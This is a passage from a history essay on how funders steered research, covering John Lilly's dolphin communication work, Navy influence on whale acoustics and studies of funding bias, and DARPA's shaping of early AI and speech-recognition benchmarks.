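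In May 1958 Lilly told the American Psychiatric Association that dolphins were probably the best prospect for communication with another species. Newspapers on both coasts reported the claim, though Burnett calls the evidence for it "small and entirely anecdotal." Lilly left NIMH that year and founded the Communication Research Institute, which built a laboratory on St Thomas in the US Virgin Islands. In his bestseller *Man and Dolphin* (1961) he predicted that people would communicate with another species "within the next decade or two."

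The book appealed to patrons with different aims. Lilly suggested that dolphins could rescue shipwrecked sailors, retrieve objects from deep water and carry out surveillance. The Navy was already interested, having acquired Knotty the year before. Astronomers thought that studying dolphins could be practice for deciphering a message from another planet, which would be in a language no human had ever spoken. Frank Drake, who had recently searched for radio signals from other civilisations, read the book and arranged for NASA to support the laboratory, according to Mind Matters' *Dolphinese* (2019). DoubleBlind's *Was John C. Lilly a Genius or a Madman?* also attributes the funding partly to the hope of talking to extraterrestrials.

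Colby names the Navy and NASA as funders of the St Thomas laboratory. At their peak, Lilly's grants exceeded half a million dollars a year (roughly five million in today's money), at least ten times NIMH's original offer. Lilly had used one patron's methods to reach a question of his own, then found new patrons for it by telling each what it might gain. This fits the view that scientists use their funders as much as funders use them.

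At the institute Lilly gave up brain stimulation and tried to teach dolphins to speak. Shiga's *Closed-World and Green-World Networks in the Work of John C. Lilly* describes the apparatus. A dolphin swam from its holding tank into a narrow side arm, where it heard human speech and answered with sounds. Lilly's group compared the number, timing and pitch of the bursts of sound in the speech and in the dolphin's answers. Later a tape recorder replaced the human speaker and a machine handed out the fish. Lilly and two colleagues published on how dolphins matched the number of bursts. This can be measured without a listener judging whether the dolphin's sounds resemble words, but a dolphin that answers five syllables with five bursts may not have understood any of them.

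Other work at the institute depended heavily on how the listener interpreted a dolphin's sounds. Lilly's colleague Margaret Howe lived with a dolphin in rooms flooded eighteen inches deep, so that it would hear English all day. The astronomer Carl Sagan visited and scratched a dolphin called Elvar, who leapt up and made a sound that Sagan heard as "More!" Lilly told him that this was one of the words Elvar knew. Sagan was delighted but later wondered about the quality of the research, according to Bunk's *Tripping on LSD at the Dolphin Research Lab*. His doubts were reasonable, because people who hope to hear a word often do. Judges who didn't know what the dolphin was supposed to say would have made a better test.

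In the later 1960s Lilly gave LSD to the dolphins and took it himself. His funding fell away, and many of his colleagues left.

### Why the money stopped

The Navy stayed interested in talking to dolphins after it stopped supporting Lilly, so a loss of interest probably doesn't explain why it dropped him. It also paid Dwight Batteau and Peter Markey, who built a "Man to Dolphin Translator" that moved a human voice into the higher range that dolphins hear well, and it showed the device at work in a promotional film. Shiga adds that some of Lilly's colleagues moved to other Navy-funded studies of dolphin communication.

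NASA may be a different case, because it could have dropped its dolphin research even if the results had been good. Its budget fell steeply after 1966, and research meant as practice for talking with extraterrestrials must have been easy to cut.

Steingo (2023), in *Lilly's Wager*, blames Lilly's results and methods. Lilly never taught a dolphin to speak, and the LSD damaged his standing. Shiga gives more weight to a change in how Lilly worked. Researchers at the institute deliberately chose to believe that dolphins were highly intelligent and wanted to communicate, then studied what happened when they acted on that belief. Lilly wrote in 1967 that with any other hypothesis "we have no success whatsoever in dealing communicatively with them." A funder could learn very little from this, since the experiment worked only for people who already accepted its conclusion.

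On this evidence, poor results explain the end of Lilly's funding better than a loss of interest does, at least for the Navy. But his results looked poor partly because he had promised conversation with dolphins within a decade or two, and matching bursts of sound fell far short of that.

Louis Herman, a psychologist at the University of Hawaii, asked a more modest question: whether dolphins could understand sentences. He, Richards and Wolz reported the results in *Comprehension of sentences by bottlenosed dolphins* (1984). One dolphin, Phoenix, learned a language of computer-generated sounds, and another, Akeakamai, learned one of arm gestures. Word order affected meaning, so in Akeakamai's language "hoop pipe fetch" meant "take the pipe to the hoop" and "pipe hoop fetch" meant "take the hoop to the pipe". Both dolphins responded correctly far more often than by chance, even to sentences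 that were new to them. The people giving the gestures wore opaque goggles so they couldn't cue her with their eyes, and observers who didn't know the command recorded what the dolphin did.

Both ONR and the National Science Foundation (NSF) supported Herman's research, which is further evidence that better-controlled work on the question could still find money. The Navy's needs can't fully explain this support, because the NSF had no use for trained dolphins. Yet the research that did well was about people giving dolphins commands, whereas Lilly had wanted the dolphins to answer. What dolphins say to each other was of less practical value to the Navy, which used them to retrieve objects.

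### Sonar and the concepts of whale science

Ritts and Shiga look for the Navy's influence in how scientists think about whales. Early in the Cold War, sonar operators mostly considered whales a nuisance, because a whale could hide the sound of a submarine or be mistaken for one. Operators learned to ignore what they called "biologics," but they had to recognise the animals to ignore them reliably, so the Navy had scientists sort and describe their sounds. It issued training records, including *Whale and Porpoise Voices* (1962) by William Schevill and William Watkins of Woods Hole. Whale scientists adopted the Navy's spectrograms, which are pictures of how the pitch and strength of a sound change over time, and its practice of locating a source from the sound's arrival times, as in the SOFAR plan.

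Biologists also took over some of the Navy's vocabulary. Ritts and Shiga quote papers in which killer whales perceive "targets," dolphins have "detection thresholds" and large whales manage "energy budgets." The last two are weak examples, because psychologists such as Fletcher at Bell Labs measured thresholds in human hearing long before the Cold War, and ecologists draw up energy budgets for animals of every kind. The contrast between signal and noise is a better example. Sonar officers once worried that whales drowned out the sound of submarines. Biologists kept that framing but made the whale the listener, and they now worry that ships drown out whale calls.

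Ritts and Shiga also report that acoustics experts, rather than university specialists in marine mammals, usually reviewed the Navy-funded studies. If so, the reviewers could catch errors in the physics but were less likely to ask whether the researchers had misinterpreted the animal.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the Navy. Light fades quickly in the sea and sound travels far, so anyone studying whales would probably have listened to them. One whale scientist told Ritts and Shiga that the field relies on sound because of "what you can measure and record." Ritts and Shiga partly accept this explanation, and they warn against assuming that the military determined everything. Naval scientists often failed to make sense of the ocean, and their better instruments sometimes picked up sounds that nobody could explain. Whale scientists later became more independent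 because their funding was more varied.

Research on humpback song used naval methods for purposes far from the navy's. Scientists had known of the sounds since the 1940s but considered them noise. Frank Watlington, an engineer at a listening station in Bermuda, recorded them and gave tapes to the biologist Roger Payne. Payne released an album in 1970, and the next year he and Scott McVay described the calls in *Science* as long, repeating songs. Steingo, following Burnett, argues that Lilly had prepared the public to hear whales this way. The album became an emblem of the campaign against whaling, and the United States passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act in 1972. Environmental groups later used the act against naval sonar, which no patron of the original research can have wanted.

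### ATOC and the dispute over bias

The Acoustic Thermometry of Ocean Climate experiment (ATOC) was a plan to measure ocean warming with loud pulses in the deep sound channel. Walter Munk of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography led it, and the Defense Department provided most of the money. In 1994 Linda Weilgart, a whale biologist at Dalhousie University in Canada, warned other biologists by email that the pulses might harm whales. The protest that followed delayed the experiment, and its sponsors agreed to fund a study of marine mammals alongside it. The biologists who ran the study found small changes in how far humpback whales travelled between surfacings but no dramatic reactions. In 2000 a National Research Council committee concluded that the study had not shown whether the sound affected the animals.

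The biologists' money thus came through a project whose future depended on their answer. This doesn't show that they shaded their findings, and a short study of animals that spend most of their time underwater would probably have been inconclusive anyway. But the arrangement gave critics a reason for suspicion that the biologists couldn't remove, however careful they were.

The dispute grew sharper after whales stranded in the Bahamas in March 2000, and the Navy accepted that its own sonar was the most likely cause. Whitehead pointed out that the Navy partly funded every speaker at a conference session on noise and marine mammals, and compared this to the tobacco industry funding a session on lung cancer. Other biologists took this as an attack on their honesty. In *Signal-to-Noise*, a letter to *Marine Mammal Science*, Weilgart, Whitehead, Rendell and colleagues (2005) replied that the fault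 lay in the funding structure. They stated that the Navy paid for 70 per cent of marine mammal research in the United States and half of that done worldwide, citing a talk by the Navy's own chief oceanographer. They proposed that an independent body distribute the Navy's money.

Weilgart and colleagues also cited emails that the Navy had disclosed in a lawsuit. They said the emails showed that naval officials thought ONR-funded scientists owed the Navy something when they spoke in public about noise. If they are right, this is more serious than a general conflict of interest. But Ritts and Shiga point out that Payne and Christopher Clark, both outspoken critics of naval sonar, received ONR grants for many years.

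Wade, Whitehead and Weilgart (2010), in *Conflict of interest in research on anthropogenic noise and marine mammals*, tried to measure the bias. They compared six reviews of research on how man-made noise affects marine mammals. A conservation group had funded one, organisations with no particular stake had funded two, and the Navy had helped fund the other three, which the National Research Council produced. They counted each review's citations to studies that found an effect, no effect, or some of each. The share reporting no effect was lowest in the conservation group's review, higher in the two independent ones and highest in those with Navy money. They then traced who had funded the cited studies.

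Military-funded studies were 2.3 times as likely as the others to appear in the reviews as finding no effect. According to the Acoustic Ecology Institute's commentary, *Bias in Military (or Conservation) Funded Ocean Noise Research*, slightly under 30 per cent of the 67 military-funded studies found no effect, about half found an effect and a fifth found both. The 2.3 ratio implies that about one in eight of the comparison studies found no effect. Most of the research the Navy paid for therefore reported that noise affected the animals, at least in some respects.

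The ratio of 2.3 depends on which studies were in the comparison group, and the accounts differ on this. Wade and colleagues' abstract compares military-funded studies with all studies that had no military funding, while the commentary leaves out those funded by conservation groups and industry. Conservation groups had funded 19 of the studies, and none of these reported only an absence of effects. Including them would lower the share of comparison studies that reported only an absence of effects, which would raise the ratio. Some of the 2.3 would then reflect the conservation groups' choices.

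Wade and colleagues also found that much of the difference came from research done at military institutions. University scientists with Navy grants reported no effect about as often as scientists funded by neither side. They reported no effect 1.64 times as often as everyone else, including conservation-funded scientists, but that difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore offers little support for the common suspicion that academics softened their results to keep their grants.

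Six reviews is also a very small sample, and the reviews had different purposes. The institute pointed out in its commentary that one of the independent reviews was a book chapter on the *impacts* of noise, which one would expect to cite few studies that found none. The Navy-supported review with the most "no effect" citations dealt with the hard question of when small disturbances start to matter for a whole population. The other two Navy-supported reviews cited a smaller share of "no effect" studies than one of the independent reviews did. This is consistent with Briscoe's statement that ONR paid for the National Research Council's reports without directing them, although citation counts can't show what a sponsor said.

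Counting conclusions also can't separate conclusion bias from agenda steering. Suppose the Navy funds studies of how loud a sound must be to cause temporary hearing loss, and a conservation group funds studies of how faint a sound can be and still make whales change course. The Navy's studies will report "no effect" at many sound levels where the conservation group's studies report an effect, and both can be correct. A fair test would compare studies of the same species, sound and reaction, but there were too few such studies. In a follow-up, *Bias in Estimates of Numbers of Marine Mammals Affected by Underwater Noise*, Bain raises the related problem that scientists have to use models to apply limited data to new situations. He suggests that even a straightforward use of such data may give a biased answer.

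Wade and colleagues also had a stake in the result. Weilgart had started the protest against ATOC, and she and Whitehead had published their complaint about Navy money in 1995, fifteen years before their count. Their figures may still be right, and they reported the finding about university scientists even though it weakened their case.

The U.S. Navy now pays for research on the harm its sonar may do. Its *Marine Species Monitoring and Research* puts Navy spending on marine mammal research at about $250 million over a decade, and lists improving the basis for estimating the effects of the Navy's own activities as one aim. Strandings, protests and lawsuits did more to bring this about than anything in the earlier research.

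### New patrons for an old question

Technology companies and philanthropists have recently taken an interest in what whales and dolphins communicate to each other. Project CETI, founded in 2020, studies sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica with donations raised largely through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme run by the TED conferences. Sperm whales exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2024 that the whales vary the rhythm and tempo of codas and sometimes add an extra click, and that these variations can be combined. In 2025 Beguš and colleagues, also working with CETI, described two recurring patterns in the pitch structure of the clicks and compared them to vowels.

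The Earth Species Project, a non-profit whose donors include the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, builds AI models for animal sounds in general. It trained NatureLM-audio, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, on human speech and music as well as animal recordings, and the model can identify some species that were missing from its training data. In April 2025 Google announced DolphinGemma, made with the Georgia Institute of Technology and the Wild Dolphin Project, which has followed Atlantic spotted dolphins in the Bahamas since 1985. The model predicts the next sound in a sequence of dolphin sounds, much as a chatbot predicts words, and is small enough to run on a phone. Google presented it as a way to find patterns, not as a translator.

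These patrons also steer the research. Companies that succeeded by training models on huge amounts of text naturally favor a version of the problem that calls for huge amounts of sound. Prediction can show that the sounds have structure, but to learn what a sound means, someone still has to record which animal made it and what happened next, or play it back and watch how the animals respond. Generating convincing dolphin whistles with a model doesn't show that they mean anything, which is a new form of the difficulty Lilly had with Elvar's "More!"

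In May 2025 the Coller Dolittle Challenge, a prize for research on communication with animals, gave its first annual award of $100,000 to a team led by Laela Sayigh of Woods Hole. Each bottlenose dolphin has its own signature whistle that works rather like a name. Sayigh's team found other whistles that many dolphins in Sarasota Bay, Florida, share, and playback experiments suggested that one of them may serve as an alarm. A private foundation funded the prize, but the team's evidence came from decades of recordings of known dolphins, some made with suction-cup tags that ONR had helped to develop.

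## How defence money changed the test of success in early AI

Dolphin research shows what can happen when patrons leave. In early artificial intelligence (AI), the main patron stayed for decades but changed what it wanted in return. From the 1960s through the 1990s, most American money for AI came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, or DARPA from 1972). At first the agency trusted a few laboratories to decide what was worth doing. By the late 1980s, in speech research, it was scoring competing programs on the same test.

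### Money with few conditions

AI researchers wanted computers to do things that people need intelligence to do. The field started small, partly with private money. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for its founding workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing. The Air Force paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems in logic. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started a project in 1957 with "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch." A military-funded laboratory provided these in return for their help supervising some of its graduate students.

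In 1962 ARPA opened an Information Processing Techniques Office under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, and its spending grew quickly. MIT's Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to share one computer, received $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI. That share would have paid for a hundred Dartmouth workshops every year. The National Research Council found that the money came with few specific objectives. ARPA also built up the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon University), where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked, and Stanford, where McCarthy moved in 1963. In 1965 it gave Stanford enough extra money to improve its computers and start five large AI projects.

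ARPA supported these groups without formal competitive review and did not make them promise particular results, as the historian Thomas Haigh describes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM). The agency was close to the scientists it funded. Licklider had taught at MIT before he joined ARPA, and at ARPA he directed a great deal of money to MIT. He later returned to MIT to run Project MAC, then went back to his old job at ARPA.

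Licklider argued in 1964 that AI was central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to advanced command and control, the systems that officers use to follow events and direct their forces. He read this broadly and funded work on theorem proving, graphics and the understanding of ordinary language. The Good Science Project quotes the historians Norberg and O'Neill, who wrote that the directors of his ARPA office sought "a contribution to the country which included a contribution to the military," a test that almost any advance in computing could pass.

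As with oceanography, historians disagree about whether the military steered early AI researchers or the researchers used military money for their own ends. Haigh reports Paul Edwards's view that military concerns with command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's ideas. Haigh himself sees the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a small part of Cold War spending to their own obsessions. Minsky claimed that Defense Department money did less intellectual harm than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have done. He was hardly neutral, but the National Research Council also found that leading researchers could regard their work as essentially free of immediate applications for the first ten to fifteen years.

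ARPA still steered the field through the people it chose. Newell, Simon, McCarthy and Minsky all favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write rules and the computer applies them to symbols. The main rival was the neural network, a set of simple connected units whose settings a program adjusts from examples. The armed forces were willing to fund neural networks, and the Navy supported the laboratory where Frank Rosenblatt developed his. But Minsky and Seymour Papert then published a book suggesting that the simple networks of the time were hopelessly limited. In *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, Alspector and Dietterich (2020) hold the book partly responsible for the decline in funding that followed. Research on neural networks continued, though largely outside AI, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The preference for symbols seems to have come from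 the scientists ARPA trusted and not from any military need.

### Translation for government readers

Machine translation had a more definite customer. For about a decade the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid researchers to make computers translate, mainly from Russian. In 1964, at the agencies' request, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs.

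ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two grounds on which an agency could support such research. The field might be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, which was roughly how Licklider had justified AI. Or the research might clearly promise to cut costs soon, improve performance or meet an operational need. The committee decided that most of the support for machine translation had rested on the second, practical ground, so it compared the machines with human translators.

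The machine translations were poor. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. When an editor corrected the output, these gaps shrank to 3, 11 and 13 per cent. One program translated guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets," and another wrote "cages of different fabrics" where the Russian author had meant cells of different tissues.

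Editing also used up most of the savings from machine translation. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. A government service that employed freelance translators charged $16 per thousand English words and did better work. It had about 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month, and the committee concluded that "there is no emergency in the field of translation."

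ALPAC wanted research on computers and language to continue. It recommended that agencies support linguistics as a science, whether or not it helped translators, and Pierce proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. This would have been an increase, since the committee estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over ten years. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) thinks that American research on machine translation received closer to $12 million or $13 million, because much of the Air Force's share probably went on computer equipment.

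The negative findings had much more effect than the proposal. Hutchins says they ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. But the field was already in trouble. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, its first full-time researcher, had argued in 1960 that machine translation was not worth the cost (Hirst 2013). Government-funded projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended before the committee reported, and Georgetown's had received no funding after 1963. Nelson (1967) found that only a few American institutions still had projects. Some of these lasted for years, including Wayne State University's, which ran until 1972.

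The choice of customer also mattered. Hutchins faults ALPAC for considering only the American government's need to read Russian and ignoring commerce, industry and other languages. *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (Hutchins, 2014) records that research continued in Canada, France and Germany. By 1976 a Montreal group had a successful system for translating weather reports, and that year the Commission of the European Communities installed Systran, a general translation program, to cope with its growing mass of documents. Even the US Air Force had installed Systran in 1970. ALPAC was probably right about the quality and cost of the systems it examined. But it had asked what they were worth to a government with plenty of Russian translators, and people elsewhere took its answer as a judgement of machine translation in general.

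### Mansfield, Lighthill and Heilmeier

In November 1969 Congress changed the test for research funding across the Defense Department. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969) barred the department from spending that year's money on research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." It became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield, but The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) credited it to another senator, J. William Fulbright, and predicted that it would change little at Harvard.

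Mansfield complained that the department had spent $400 million in a year on research unconnected to its mission. According to Physics Today, officials replied that the figure covered all their relatively basic research, and that much of it was relevant to military needs. The amendment's supporters wanted to reduce military influence on universities. The NSF took over several of the department's programmes in basic computer science, but AI researchers who stayed with ARPA had to show a closer link to the military than before.

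The amendment's effect depended heavily on the managers who applied it. The restriction originally covered only one year's money, and in May 1970 the House of Representatives voted to drop it for the next. But Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that defence officials were going beyond the law and using its test of military relevance to stop projects that still had money from earlier years. The Office of Naval Research, by contrast, had invented statements of military relevance so that its oceanographers could continue their work.

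At ARPA, Lawrence Roberts took over the computing office in the same year as the Mansfield amendment and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line. The National Research Council found that funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not fall much, but managers asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. The law's effect is hard to separate from that of Roberts's reorganisation, because a separate budget line would have drawn questions from Congress even without the amendment.

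Britain is a partial test of the military explanation because its main funder of AI research was civilian. That funder, the Science Research Council, commissioned a survey of AI from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, who reported in 1973. According to Haigh, Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer research that helped to explain the brain, but opposed funding the more ambitious work that was supposed to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence.

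AI researchers had given any funder reason to be disappointed. In 1960 Simon had predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every job in an organisation. Lighthill's report shows that a civilian council with no military motive could also turn against AI, so failed promises alone might explain the change in the United States. The report is weak evidence that the research had failed, though, because the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country, as Haigh points out. That makes it closer to conclusion bias than to an independent check.

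A US Defense Department panel that included some leading AI researchers asked similar questions about ARPA's programme. Its findings informed George Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA who became DARPA's director in 1975. The agency moved money out of robotics and into research with a stated mission. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), whose work on a mobile robot called Shakey had produced lasting advances in planning and machine vision. The computer scientist Saul Amarel, quoted by the National Research Council, did not blame Lighthill's report for the change, saying "it didn't affect this country."

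The Good Science Project treats Heilmeier's time as the first prominent period in which DARPA defined military usefulness narrowly. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, describes him more favourably, as a mediator between the Pentagon's leaders and researchers who preferred to follow their own questions. She thinks he fought to keep AI both research-oriented and capable of practical use. Her account is plausible, since a director who could show officers some use for AI could better defend the rest of the budget.

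### Was there a first AI winter?

Haigh argues that there was no "AI winter" in the 1970s. In the usual account, ALPAC, the Mansfield Amendment and Lighthill together brought on the first such winter, a collapse in funding and confidence from about 1974 to 1980. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI, part of the Association for Computing Machinery, about doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. The association's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

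Haigh thinks the story of an AI winter reflects the experience of a few famous laboratories. Their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so any trouble they had with DARPA became a large part of how AI researchers remember the period. Meanwhile, AI spread to many universities that had never had a large DARPA contract.

These figures are good evidence that interest grew but a poor measure of research money. Joining a special interest group costs far less than running a laboratory, and a book that attacks AI can use the phrase as often as one that praises it. Haigh presents the figures only as a first step and allows that researchers at the best-known laboratories may have suffered. He gets more direct support from the National Research Council's finding that DARPA money for the three main centres did not fall much either.

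The evidence from the 1970s supports a change in terms at the main centres and a shift of money between subjects, but not a general collapse, at least for the United States. Machine translation and robotics lost support, as did Michie's laboratory in Britain. This is consistent with the growth in membership that Haigh reports, because a patron can change which questions get the large grants while the field triples in size. Haigh also accepts that there was a real winter in the late 1980s, after a boom in commercial AI.

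### Numerical targets for speech

Speech recognition shows in more detail how the test changed, because ARPA wrote down its targets. Pierce had published a letter in 1969 attacking the "untrustworthy engineers" who believed in a flexible machine for recognising continuous speech, and an academy committee he chaired advised against a large project. Roberts started one anyway in 1971. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject in a quiet room. He committed $3 million a year for five years to the Speech Understanding Research programme and planned to continue it for another five.

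Alspector and Dietterich list the main targets. Within five years, a system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from a number of speakers, and make errors of meaning in less than 10 per cent of cases. It was to use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech, so a computer that carried out a million instructions a second could take five minutes to process each second. These goals were demanding for 1971, but a system could meet them and still be too slow for an officer to talk to.

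Two teams at Carnegie Mellon took very different approaches. One built Hearsay, in which separate parts of the program each contained a different kind of knowledge about speech and posted their guesses to a shared "blackboard" for the others to use. The other team, James Baker and Raj Reddy, built DRAGON, which used a statistical method called a hidden Markov model. The model treats a recording as the product of a hidden sequence, such as the words that the speaker chose. It contains estimates of how likely each step is to follow the one before, and how likely each step is to produce a given sound. The program then looks for the words W that make this product as large as possible:

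P(recording | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability of the recording if the speaker said W, and the second is the probability that anyone would say W. "I want to go" and "I want two go" sound the same, so only the second term can separate them. It is higher for "I want to go" because people say "want to go" far more often. DRAGON could make this choice without rules of grammar. The National Research Council quotes a description of DRAGON as "nothing but numbers" and very different from the thinking of most AI researchers at Carnegie Mellon.

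HARPY, a successor to DRAGON from the same university, came closest to the targets in 1976 and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully specified at the start how the tests would run. Researchers and DARPA managers argued over whether the programme had succeeded, and the agency ended it without the second five years. Licklider later said that it had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device." Having written targets was not enough to keep the programme going, because some of its funders also wanted something to show.

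IBM, which could see a market for speech recognition, kept the statistical approach going with its own money. Baker and his wife Janet, another speech researcher, moved there in 1975. DARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

### A fixed score

DARPA came back to speech through Strategic Computing, a programme it announced in 1983 with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to develop technology broadly and find uses for it later. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, didn't think he could sell that to Congress, so he built the proposal around a pilot's assistant, a driverless vehicle and a system for managing battles at sea. According to the Good Science Project, these uses determined many of the programme's technical goals, such as recognising 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place.

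Federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, by the National Research Council's figures, and the share for applied work rose from 58 to 69 per cent. Some researchers noticed this shift, but spending on basic research also nearly doubled, from $44 million to $86 million. The council warns that the labels "basic" and "applied" are somewhat arbitrary.

The planners of the pilot's assistant needed something they could demonstrate within a few years, so they chose expert systems, programs that apply large sets of rules taken from human specialists. In a 1988 demonstration the assistant handled a stuck fuel valve and planned a new mission, though it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing. It never went into service. The same funder was also supporting speech recognition in those years, and there a different kind of test favoured statistical methods.

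Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, had restarted funding for speech research in the mid-1980s by putting evaluation first. Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, describes the arrangement as a common task, with shared training data, a formal numerical score and an open competition. In speech recognition it worked like this:

1. DARPA and the researchers agreed on a task and a way of scoring it.
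2. Every team got the same recordings, with correct transcripts, to develop its program.
3. The National Bureau of Standards, which had no program of its own to promote, helped to run the tests on new recordings.
4. The teams met to compare scores and explain their methods, and then prepared for the next round.

The usual score for transcription is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

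S is the number of words the program got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. Suppose someone says "show all ships in the northern Pacific" and the program writes "show ships in a northern Pacific." It has dropped one word and changed another, so its error rate is two in seven, or 29 per cent. If it had only changed "northern" to "southern," its error rate would have been 14 per cent, though the user would see ships in the wrong half of the ocean. The 1971 programme had counted errors of meaning. Counting words is easier and leaves less to argue about, but like Fletcher's syllable tests at Bell Labs, it takes no account of meaning.

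Managers had good reasons to like this method. In *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, Liberman (2018) presents it as an answer to Pierce, who had complained that glamour and deceit attracted money to speech research. A neutral body scored every team on recordings that nobody had seen, so a team could hardly win with an impressive demonstration. Each team also had to tell its rivals how it had got its result. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, believe that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Interactive AI Magazine, introducing an article by Liberman and Wayne, calls the method "powerful, efficient, and easy to administer." The article describes Wayne's own programme, but even critics of fixed scores would probably accept that they are easy to administer.

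The method favoured statistical programs for several reasons. Speech is ambiguous, and a program that must always give an answer scores best by picking the most likely words. According to *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, this turned the resolution of ambiguity into a "gambling game." The shared recordings gave the programs the examples they needed to estimate the odds. Frequent scoring also allowed hill climbing, which *More than Marketing?* (2024) describes as making a small change, measuring the result and keeping whatever helps. This suits statistical models because a computer can adjust their many numerical settings automatically. To improve a rule-based program, someone has to think of another rule, and a rule that captures something true about language may barely change the score.

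In none of the cases from acoustics or whale research did a measure shape the choice of methods so directly. But statistical methods had other advantages. HARPY had already done well against different targets, and IBM had pursued statistics with no DARPA score to meet. Faster computers and larger collections of data would have helped these methods under almost any test. Statistical methods would probably have won in speech recognition without the common task, but it made their win quick and hard to dispute. The National Research Council found that every participant rapidly adopted the most successful techniques, and that this may have narrowed the range of approaches.

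DARPA's evaluations also influenced researchers it did not pay. AT&T, Cambridge University and LIMSI, a French laboratory, joined because they wanted to compare their systems with the best. A funder normally steers research by giving or refusing money, but DARPA could also steer it through a contest that researchers would enter without its funding.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces many of the principles of benchmarking to Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters. It credits DARPA with using its authority and money to make those principles the norm in AI, which helped move the field from symbolic methods to machine learning, in which programs learn from examples. If that is right, DARPA's contribution was to make researchers use a method that had been available for nearly thirty years.

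Researchers still disagree about the effects of shared tests. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) draws on interviews with people who work on language technology. One recalled that DARPA used to fund wild ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, but that under Anthony Tether, director from 2001, the attitude was "show me the metrics." Many others welcomed shared tests, and one said that comparing results had brought people together to exchange ideas. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's broader complaint that shared tests encourage a scientific monoculture. They argue that scientists who need a record score to publish well will make small improvements to proven methods instead of trying new ones. They partly blame this for how quickly several rival approaches faded after neural networks took over in about 2014.

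Neural networks had been unfashionable, though. Other statistical methods dominated machine learning from the 1990s until 2012, when a neural network won the annual ImageNet contest, a test of recognising objects in photographs, by a huge margin. The fixed score let researchers show that an unfashionable method worked, much as the numerical targets of 1971 had helped DRAGON's successor. But Alspector and Dietterich explain that large networks had been impractical earlier mainly because computers were too slow, so a contest could have done little for their supporters in those years.

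A manager's discretion can help with this. Daphne Koller recalls in the same article that when she was a young professor at Stanford, most DARPA-funded work on reasoning relied on logic, while she wanted to use probabilities. She persuaded a programme manager, Dave Gunning, to support her as an exception. Her results were good enough that he and his colleagues wrote her approach into DARPA's next call for proposals.

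## How private foundations built fields by choosing people

Koller needed only one sympathetic manager at DARPA, and in the 1930s an officer of a private foundation could redirect much of a science, because university scientists had few other patrons. Kohler (1976) points out in *The Management of Science* that American government and industry spent more on research than the foundations did, but on work they designed and carried out themselves. Philanthropies, chiefly Coefficient Giving, are also the largest funders of alignment research outside the AI companies, so the record of earlier foundations is directly relevant to it.

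The Rockefeller Foundation followed a careful plan in funding what became molecular biology. The businessmen who funded gravity research after 1945 hoped for a physically impossible machine, but they helped a neglected field considerably.

### Warren Weaver's plan for biology

In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities gave buildings and endowments to the strongest universities and tried to avoid choosing research themselves, partly because they feared critics would accuse them of dictating to scientists. One Rockefeller board spent $12.2 million on the natural sciences in the United States and earmarked 1.1 per cent for research. But the universities grew too large for the Rockefeller Foundation to support from its income, and in 1928 it reorganised to fund research on subjects its own officers would pick.

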